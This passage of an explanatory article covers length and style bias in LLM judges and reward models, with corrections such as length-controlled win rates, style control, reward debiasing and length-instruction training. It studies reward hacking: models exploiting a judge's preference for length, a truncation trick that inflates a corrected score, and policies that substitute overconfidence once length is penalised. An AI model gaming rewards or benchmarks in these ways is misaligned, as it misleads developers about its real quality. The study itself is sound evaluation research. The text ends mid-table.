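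The logistic function turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The subscripts m and b stand for the tested model and the baseline, so the model term is the general difference in strength between them.

In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model vary with length. The tanh function keeps the term between −φ and φ, so extra length adds less and less. The term is 0.76φ for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96φ for an answer two standard deviations longer.

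The prompt term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. The difficulty of prompt x is γ_x, and the ψ values determine how much it affects each model. The researchers estimated the difficulties once from all the models, then fitted the remaining numbers separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

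The length-controlled win rate is the average, over all prompts, of the win probability recalculated without the length term. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 60% into 40%, as with an ordinary win rate.

In an invented example with two prompts, the model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.2. Its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.8, so the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61.

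| Prompt | Model term | Length term | Prompt term | Chance of winning | With length term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 71% | 57% |
| B | −0.2 | 0.61 | −0.5 | 48% | 33% |
| Average | | | | 60% | 45% |

Before the correction the model appears to beat the baseline, and afterwards it appears to lose to it.

The correction also lowered the scores of some real models. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel, trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling, wrote answers about 28% longer than the baseline's. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

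The largest falls in rank were among open models trained on human feedback. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with such models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. But preference training can lengthen answers even when developers aren't trying to rank highly, so the falls don't show that developers deliberately gamed the test.

The choice of score can also affect whether a developer thinks training worked and keeps the new model. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, further DPO training shortened Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers. Its ordinary win rate fell from 14.7% to 12.6%, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 13.9% to 23.3%.

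### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues also applied the correction to answers that models gave when asked to be concise or detailed. The table shows how each model's win rate changed between the two requests, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise → detailed | Gap | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% → 51.6% | 9.7 |
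| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% → 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% → 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7% → 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% → 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% → 22.0% | 6.2 |

The researchers report that the normalised standard deviation across concise, ordinary and detailed prompts fell from 25% to 10%. That figure measures relative spread, and the improvement in percentage points varied widely between models. The gap between concise and detailed prompts almost disappeared for Mixtral, shrank by only about a fifth for Claude 2.1, and grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because a request for detail can add useful content as well as words.

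The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

Closer agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't show that the new score is free of length bias either, because the site didn't correct its own ranking for length at the time. Agreement more likely improved because the GPT-4 judge had rewarded length more than human voters did, or because some models had learned to exploit that judge. Both rankings also measure preferences, and *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A judge corrected for length can therefore still be wrong about quality.

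### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for human votes, which Chatbot Arena introduced in August 2024. One reason for the change was that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above models that many users considered better.

The site already used the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into scores. LMSYS, the group behind it, added four features of the answers, namely their length in tokens and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists:

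log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

Each z compares the two answers on one feature:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the z values so that the weights (w) could be compared. The fit estimates the weights and the models' strengths together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

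Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed, with ties allowed.

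| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell furthest, while the top model stayed first. Style had therefore helped some models much more than others, but it didn't explain the top model's lead.

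Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, without style control, by default in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. This implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases in some of its votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

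Other leaderboards have adopted the idea too, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a style control for its own rankings.

### When length carries information

The main objection to these corrections is that extra length can be useful content, like the additional measles symptoms in the earlier example. In that case, comparing the answers as if they were equally long discounts some of what makes the longer one better. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

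Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people paired rewrites of answers to questions from Chatbot Arena. When the rewriter had been told only to add words, people chose the longer version about a third of the time. If the site's voters have similar tastes, they seem to prefer longer answers mostly for their content, and style control removes some credit for that content.

The AlpacaEval correction can even penalize useful length more than padding. Suppose two models both write long answers. One adds helpful detail, which the judge rewards, so its φ is large. The other adds filler, which the judge doesn't reward, so its φ is close to zero. Removing the length term lowers the first model's score much more than the second's, because φ measures how much the judge rewarded length, regardless of whether the reward was deserved.

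Defenders can reply that the corrected score measures only which model gives the better answer at a given length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes people want this comparison. Publishing rankings with and without the correction, as Arena does, lets readers see how much a model's position depends on it. A large gap is a reason to read the answers, since either padding or useful detail could have caused it.

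### Observed answers and deliberate changes

Both corrections also rely on answers whose lengths were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the answers can distort the estimated effect of length.

Refusals probably distort estimates of how much users prefer long answers. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at contests between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short, and users may vote against them because they don't help. If a regression doesn't account for refusals, those votes can look like a preference for long answers.

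AlpacaEval has a related difficulty because it estimates φ separately for each model. The estimate depends on whether the model does better on prompts where its answer is unusually long compared with the baseline's. Those may be the prompts for which it can provide the most relevant information. The prompt term adjusts for general difficulty, but it can't fully capture a particular model's knowledge. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the data couldn't separate the effect of length from the model's general strength.

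LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and says it hopes to run randomised trials. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), which extends the method to the emotional tone of answers, gives the same warning. A randomised trial could show some voters an original answer and others a shortened version with the same content, though the rewriting experiments showed that such pairs are hard to produce.

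The tests with concise and detailed prompts partly answer this objection because the researchers deliberately changed the models' instructions. The corrected scores usually moved less than the ordinary ones, as expected if the regression had captured much of the effect of length. But the prompts could change content as well as length, so the tests can't show whether the correction was the right size.

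### Moving the corrected score

Developers can still raise a length-controlled score by changing how much a model writes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then varied only the limits in its prompts. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%, and the highest score was similar to that of Mistral Medium, a different company's model.

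Six points is enough to change a model's rank, so the correction has a real weakness, but this doesn't show that it failed completely. Uncorrected win rates can vary much more, as GPT-4 Turbo's did. Some lengths may also suit the requests better than others, and a fair score should reflect that.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to game the length-corrected score. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%. But nearly all the losses were on very short answers, so the regression attributed them to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty for large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate. Anyone reading the truncated answers would notice the trick, but it might go undetected on an automated leaderboard.

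### Stating the limit in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the underlying problem is prompts that don't specify a length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages, so there is no correct length to adjust towards. The paper instead proposes stating a maximum length in the prompt and counting any answer that exceeds it as a loss.

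AlpacaEval-LI takes each prompt's word limit from the shortest answer given by the three reference models, and uses that answer as the baseline. If the tested model stays within the limit, a GPT-4 judge compares its answer with the baseline without seeing the limit.

Under this rule, any answer longer than the baseline loses automatically, so exceeding the baseline's length no longer helps. The judge may still prefer the longer of two permitted answers, which would reward models for using all the words they are allowed. The rule also penalizes an answer one word over the limit as much as one 300 words over.

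The next table compares the two approaches. Only answers within the stated limit can win, so dividing the win rate by the share of answers within the limit gives the win rate among those answers, shown in the last column.

| Model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate with a stated limit | Wins among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 57.5% | 35.7% | 59% |
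| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 46.1% | 55.0% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.1% | 40.5% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 33.2% | 34.4% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 21.4% | 32.7% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% | 22.9% | 22.5% | 24% |

The first two columns use GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline and the last two use the shortest of three answers, so the order of the models is more informative than the exact percentages. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranks fourth of these six on the length-controlled score but first when the prompt states a length limit. GPT-4 Turbo drops from second to fourth because it broke about half the limits. Among answers that met the limit, the models rank in the same order as on the length-controlled score, although those answers may have been to easier prompts.

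Statistical control is more useful than a stated length limit for ranking models on requests that don't specify a length. It also works on existing votes and answers. A stated limit requires new answers, and the resulting score combines quality with compliance, so it needs to be reported with the share of answers that break the limit.

A length-controlled win rate can't measure whether a model obeys a request for brevity. Only three of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts set a length, and the correction removes the effect of length differences, which matter to someone who asked for two sentences. Two models could therefore have the same length-controlled score even if one normally answers that request in two sentences and the other in five paragraphs.

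## Methods that remove length and style from the reward

Length-controlled win rates adjust for length after a model has written its answers. Developers can also make the adjustment earlier, in the reward, so that the policy doesn't gain from padding in the first place. The simplest way is to charge a fixed price, c, for every word:

corrected score = score − c × number of words

Suppose two answers on how to sleep better give equally good advice. The long one has 300 words and scores 2.4, and the short one has 100 words and scores 2.0. If the penalty c is 0.003 points per word, the long answer loses 0.9 points and the short one loses 0.3. Their scores become 1.5 and 1.7, so the short answer now ranks higher.

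Now suppose another user asks for a detailed plan with a reason for each step, and only the 300-word answer provides one. The reward model correctly scores that answer higher, at 2.5 against 2.0. After the same subtraction, it scores 1.6 and the other answer scores 1.7, so the correction reverses a correct ranking.

Any penalty between 0.002 and 0.0025 points per word would rank the right answer first in both cases. This works only because the reward model's scores partly reflected the request for detail. If it had scored the answers 2.4 and 2.0 both times, no single penalty could have put the short answer first for one user and the long answer first for the other.

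Researchers have tried more careful corrections to the preference data, the reward model's training, its scores after training, and the policy's training.

### Changing the preference data

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) adds training pairs that separate length from content. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers to be longer or shorter with the same meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. It also changed what answers said, for example by removing details, while keeping the length about the same.

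The researchers began with 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. When a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, GPT-4o-mini shortens A to roughly B's length, producing A′. If the reward model then scores B above A′, the researchers infer that A won because of its length. They add one training pair in which B is preferred to A′, and another in which A is preferred to a version of itself with the same length but worse content. They treated a pair as length-biased if more than half of such length changes reversed the reward model's choice, and 47% of the pairs did.

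The new label comes from the reward model's own comparison of B and A′, so it is only as reliable as that model's assessment of content. Shortening A may also have removed something useful, despite an automatic check that it preserved the meaning, and B would then be better than A′.

On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, an ordinary reward model agreed with them 24.9% of the time. Two reward models fully trained on the new pairs agreed 49.3% and 50.8% of the time. The training had removed a strong bias towards longer answers, but the models did no better than guessing on these pairs. Their average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was also close to 50%, like the ordinary model's.

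Even so, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with one of the new reward models produced answers about 45% shorter than a policy trained with the ordinary one. Its length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chatbot was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary model's policy. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with an older debiasing method produced similarly short answers and scored only 12.2%. The gain is surprisingly large for reward models that were so close to chance on the benchmarks. They may have been more accurate on this policy's answers than on the benchmark answers.

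Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with more padding, jargon or another unwanted feature is always rejected. Across their five features, this cut average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. But such pairs train a reward model to penalize a feature rather than ignore it. That is reasonable for padding but not for lists, which people in the same study usually preferred. Kim and colleagues' equal-length pairs avoid this problem because neither answer can win by being shorter.

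### Training the reward model to ignore length

Another approach keeps the preference data and changes what the reward model learns from it. ODIN, a 2024 method that later papers often use as a baseline, gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, and the policy then trains on the quality score alone.

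ODIN uses the Pearson correlation, which detects only straight-line relationships. If answers of 50, 150 and 250 words score 1, 2 and 1 regardless of content, length alone determines the score, but the Pearson correlation is zero.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, deal with this by learning the shape of the bias. Their method, FiMi-RM, begins with an ordinary reward model that favours length. A small second network then learns to predict the reward model's score from nothing but the number of tokens in the answer. Finally, the reward model trains further on

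loss = preference loss + |correlation between its score and the score predicted from length|

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, which keeps the reward model predicting labellers' choices. The other term penalises scores that are predictable from length alone. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small one can learn any new link between score and length that the reward model develops.

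The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in places fell slightly. A fixed penalty per word that suits short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much. But the training data were short dialogue replies, mostly under 300 tokens, so the curve gives little evidence about five-paragraph answers.

The table shows results for reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The accuracy columns separate test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. The last two columns give the average answer length after best-of-8 selection and after DPO on pairs that each reward model labelled.

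| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Tokens, best-of-8 | Tokens, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 | 254 |
| Fixed price per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 | 174 |

FiMi-RM became less accurate when people had preferred the longer answer and more accurate when they had preferred the shorter one, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. A policy trained with DPO using FiMi-RM wrote answers about a third shorter than one trained using the ordinary reward model, and its length-controlled win rate was 62.2%, compared with 58.6%.

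But the small network takes only the answer's length as input, not the prompt. FiMi-RM therefore discourages any link between length and score, even when longer answers deserve higher scores. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are statistically independent. In their method, DIR, a small classifier receives the difference between the reward model's internal representations of two answers and guesses which answer is longer. The reward model trains on

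loss = preference loss + λ × debiasing loss

The debiasing loss is large when those representations help the classifier identify the longer answer, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Because the classifier needs only a label for each pair, the same method can also target formatting or flattery.

The improvement for length was small. On answers from RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods compared. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variation in scores explained by a linear relationship with length fell from about 28% to 22%. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless. If answers tend to score higher on prompts that need long answers, score and length will be correlated even if length never affects which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

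The ordinary model's 0.533 is surprising, because the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Li and colleagues conclude that standard reward training is prone to teaching the model that longer is better. The difference between prompts could also explain some of the result. Either way, a reward model's scores can still correlate with length even when the preferred answers are shorter on average.

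DIR did much better on formatting. In a test modelled on Zhang and colleagues' planted preferences, an ordinary reward model gave the higher score to the bold or list version of an otherwise identical answer in about nine pairs out of ten. With DIR, the bold version scored higher in 51.2% of pairs and the list version in 52.0%. A method designed specifically for formatting achieved about the same. These pairs are an easier test than ordinary answers of different lengths because only the formatting varies. And 50% may not be the right target, since people often prefer structured answers.

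### Correcting a finished reward model

Training a new reward model is expensive, and many developers use one that another group has released. Post-hoc calibration, a method by Huang and colleagues, corrects a reward model's scores without retraining it. It estimates the typical score at each length by fitting a line through the scores of answers of similar length, then subtracts that estimate. If answers of around 300 words average 1.9 and answers of around 100 words average 1.2, a 300-word answer's score drops from 2.4 to 0.5 and a 100-word answer's from 2.0 to 0.8.

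This correction can introduce a bias against longer answers, because it estimates the typical score at each length from answers to many different prompts. Suppose one question has answers of 50 and 100 words that both score 1, and a harder question has answers of 300 and 350 words that both score 2. Longer answers score higher overall, although length makes no difference to the score on either question. The best-fitting line through the four scores rises by about 0.19 points for every 50 words. Subtracting it brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but the longer answer to each question now scores about 0.19 points below the shorter one.

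Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the calibration on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' length experiment. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the overall correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the link to length was stronger than before. The correlation among answers to the same prompt is the one that matters for training, because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both compare such answers.

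Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers, h, that it computes for an answer just before it produces a score. They averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions to school mathematics problems, subtracted the average for concise correct solutions, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction in the space of activations that tracks verbosity. They then remove it:

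new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far an answer's activations point in the verbose direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. With α at 1, the new activations have no component in that direction.

In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the activations. If the weights are w, the edit changes the score by −α × (p · h) × (w · p). For example, suppose α is 1 and p · h is 2 for a verbose answer and 0.5 for a concise one. If w · p is 0.4, because the reward model rewards verbosity, the verbose answer loses 0.8 points and the concise one loses 0.2. If w · p is −0.4, because the model penalises verbosity, they gain those amounts instead. The same procedure can therefore correct a reward model that favours length or one that has overcorrected.

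The test results fit this account. On RewardBench2, the edit cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers. It raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had given padded mathematics answers lower scores. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues also used the edited reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to everyday prompts. The average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models. For this test they had to compute a new verbosity direction from everyday answers, so a direction computed from one kind of task may not work for another.

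They also removed a direction for expressions of doubt. Afterwards, every model preferred the plain version of an answer on questions it could answer correctly and the hedged version on those it got wrong, which is close to what a user would want. Sycophancy was harder to remove. Edits that made reward models agree less with users' wrong answers also made them agree less with correct ones, or had other drawbacks.

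The strength of the edit matters too. In the test with confidence labels, a full-strength edit raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but increasing the strength (α) to 1.5 lowered it to almost zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even the full-strength edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The edit removed some useful information about whether the answer was right.

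### Charging for length while training the policy

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues added a length term to its objective. The derivation of DPO shows how such a term works. If training is meant to maximise reward minus c points per token, with the usual KL penalty, the reward implied by a policy becomes

implied reward = β × log(current probability / starting probability) + c × length

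up to a constant that cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. Suppose labellers' choices imply that the chosen answer is 0.4 points better, and that it is 100 tokens longer. If c is 0.002, length already accounts for 0.2 points, so the policy has to learn a preference of only 0.2. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the policy has to learn a preference of 0.6.

In tests by Li and colleagues, adding the length term to DPO shortened answers modestly, from 437 tokens to 407 for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 701 to 691 for another. Each model's win rate against its starting version rose by about 2 points. Adding DIR's debiasing loss instead gave slightly shorter answers and higher win rates.

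In reinforcement learning, a fixed penalty per token lets the policy raise its reward by shortening a bad answer without improving it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report that every fixed penalty they tried rapidly shortened answers and worsened performance. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), scales the reward by multiplication instead of subtracting from it.

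GR3 builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It replaces each reward R, which lies between 0 and 1, with

R / (1 + α × answer's length / group's average length)

The researchers set α, here the strength of the length adjustment, to 0.33. If the group averages 1,000 tokens, a 500-token answer keeps about 86% of its reward and a 2,000-token answer keeps about 60%. Shortening a good answer with a reward of 0.9 from 2,000 tokens to 500 raises its adjusted reward by 0.23. The same cut raises the adjusted reward of a bad answer, with a reward of 0.1, by less than 0.03, so shortening bad answers gains little. Length is compared with other answers to the same prompt, so questions that need long answers aren't penalised relative to those that don't.

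The researchers used a short trial run to choose the largest α at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length would almost always still score above the group's mean. With α at 1, answers became much shorter but the model improved less.

The table shows average length and score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Model | Before this training | Ordinary GRPO | GR3 |
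|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tokens | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 |
| Qwen3-8B, score | 77.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, tokens | 1,139 | 2,374 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-4B, score | 66.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers. GR3 reached similar or higher scores while answers grew little or not at all for the larger model and about 21% for the smaller one, so most of GRPO's extra length wasn't needed for the improvement. But GR3 only limited the growth, and the answers were still long. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, 1,178 tokens is about 900 words.

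The experiment also shows how much training can amplify a weak preference. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had only slightly favoured longer answers to everyday instructions in Fein and colleagues' tests, but training on its scores without any control on length doubled the length of the answers.

### What a length penalty can make worse

Lamparth and colleagues make the most serious criticism of these methods. A reward model usually has several biases, and the traits it favours tend to occur together. If developers stop rewarding one trait, the policy may raise its score through another. They call this reward bias substitution.

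They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model that GR3 used. Some runs had no length penalty, and others subtracted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
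| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. In the third row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training without the penalty left stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at about their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't reliably change either. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

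Accuracy falls much more than confidence rises, and the experiment doesn't show that one change caused the other. Shorter answers leave a model less space to reason before stating a fact, which could lower accuracy by itself. Confidence could rise because hedges add words and reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Whatever the cause, answers that are less accurate and more confident are worse for people who rely on them.

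The penalty was also steep. In the DIR experiments, Li, Cheng and colleagues tried a penalty of only 0.1 points per 100 tokens. The two policies trained with it scored 1.8 and 4.5 points lower on TriviaQA than those trained with a standard Skywork reward model, compared with the 15-point loss here. Scores from different reward models aren't strictly comparable, but a gentler penalty may well do less damage, though it can still do some. One of the two policies scored 76.0% on school mathematics, down from 83.9% before training.

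Other evidence also ties length to traits that developers care about. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward that favours short answers could therefore encourage a model to side with the user, although the training experiment showed no reliable increase in this behaviour.

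Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference training. Five showed real performance falling in at least one setting; in two cases, the drop appeared when the reviewers repeated the tests. Another twelve measured the resulting policy and reported an improvement, but didn't report what happened to a stated set of other traits. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the policy had improved. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. None reported enough to rule out substitution, but the review doesn't show that it happened in all of them. The 30 include Fein and colleagues' activation edit, and Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so the criticism also applies to their own method.

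### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the problem

Most tests of a corrected reward model use answers collected in advance. They can show that the model has stopped scoring longer answers higher, but not which answers a policy will write after training on the new scores. That depends partly on what the policy tended to write before training.

In an invented example, a policy can write a long answer, a short careful one or a short overconfident one. The original reward model scores them 1.0, 0.7 and 0.8. A length correction lowers the long answer's score to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged. Two starting models each write long answers half the time, but one rarely writes overconfident ones and the other often does. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives these shares of overconfident answers:

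| Starting model | Before training | After training, original reward | After training, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely overconfident | 1% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Often overconfident | 25% | 6% | 61% |

The correction makes long answers much rarer with both starting models. Most of the answers that replace them are careful with one model and overconfident with the other. The reward model is identical in both rows, so any test that only scores a fixed set of answers must give it the same result in both.

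Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model and give identical measurements on the fixed test answers. The correction succeeds in the first case, improves the policy but changes an unrelated trait in the second, causes harmful substitution in the third, and makes the policy worse in the fourth. Knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help tell these cases apart, because the missing information is about answers outside the test set.

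Their remedy is to measure what the policy writes. Developers would use the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, then compare the results with those from the original reward model. They would report at least correctness and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with two or more starting models from different families. They would also report whether the correction changed the spread of the scores, since larger gaps between scores have the same effect on training as a smaller β.

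This would catch the failure in the TriviaQA experiment, but it could miss a policy that switches to a habit developers don't measure. Developers must also judge which changes are bad. For instance, if a length penalty makes a chatbot use fewer lists, some users will consider that an improvement too.

### A shorter default is not obedience

Even a correction without side effects may do little to improve how a chatbot responds to instructions. A fixed penalty per word lowers a long answer's score relative to a short one's by the same amount on every prompt, so it makes long answers less likely for all users, including those who want them.

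An extension of the earlier example shows this. The reward model still always scores long answers 0.3 points higher, and β is still 0.1. The starting model gives long answers 50% of the time by default and 10% when a user asks for brevity, as before, and we now add that it gives them 90% of the time when a user asks for detail. The table shows the share of long answers in each case after training.

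| Reward during training | Detail requested | No request | Brevity requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 99% | 95% | 69% |
| Penalty of 0.3 points on the long answer | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Penalty of 0.6 points on the long answer | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |

Users who ask for brevity get a short answer much more often with either penalty. But in every row, the request divides the odds of a long answer by nine, as it did before training, so the policy has become no more responsive to the instruction. With the larger penalty, a test that used only requests for brevity would show almost perfect compliance, even though most users who asked for detail would get a short answer.

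More elaborate corrections can have the same limitation. FiMi-RM's small network takes only length as input, and DIR's classifier learns only which answer is longer, so neither method teaches the reward model when a user wants a short answer. GR3 compares answers to the same prompt, but it gives a shorter answer the same relative advantage whether the user asked for two sentences or a full report. With all three methods, any adjustment to the user's request has to come from how the reward model or the policy already handles the prompt.

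Some of the studies report scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Li, Cheng and colleagues found that one Llama model's score rose from 72.8% to 78.0% after training with DIR, but fell to 65.5% with the plain length penalty. Zhao and colleagues report a score of 19.0% after training with FiMi-RM, slightly higher than the 17.4% with an ordinary reward model. These results suggest that removing a bias needn't harm instruction-following, but that a crude penalty can. IFEval combines many kinds of instruction, though, so its scores don't show whether the models became better at keeping answers short on request. The most direct evidence is in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, where a length-penalised DPO model wrote shorter answers by default but hardly adjusted their length when the prompt stated a limit.

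## Methods that train models to obey a stated length

Removing length from the reward can shorten a chatbot's default answers, but when a user asks for two sentences, the reward needs to take length into account. Other methods keep length in the reward and score it according to the request.

### Making the preferred answer lose

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trains models to obey a stated length by adding word limits to ordinary preference pairs, a method called length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). For example, if labellers preferred a 200-word answer on how to sleep better to a 100-word one, LIFT would make two more training pairs from the same answers.

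| Limit in the prompt | Preferred answer |
|---|---|
| None (original pair) | 200 words |
| 150 words or less | 100 words |
| 210 words or less | 200 words |

The 150 is a random number between the two lengths, and the 210 is the longer answer's length plus 10. If labellers had preferred the 100-word answer, it would win in all three rows.

Because the same two answers appear in both orders, a model has to take account of the limit to get all three pairs right. But it could do quite well by writing briefly whenever it sees a limit, whatever the number. The researchers made 5,954 pairs with limits from 2,977 OpenAssistant pairs, and by their method the shorter answer should win about 68% of them. (The paper reports 1,083 pairs in which the order swaps, but its own rule implies 1,894.) In the original pairs, the longer answer wins 64% of the time.

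The next table compares LIFT with ordinary DPO and with Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO (R-DPO), which penalises length. The R-DPO row uses the stronger of the two penalties tested.

| Model and training | Over the limit when the prompt omits it | Over the limit when the prompt states it | Average words, omitted → stated |
|---|---|---|---|
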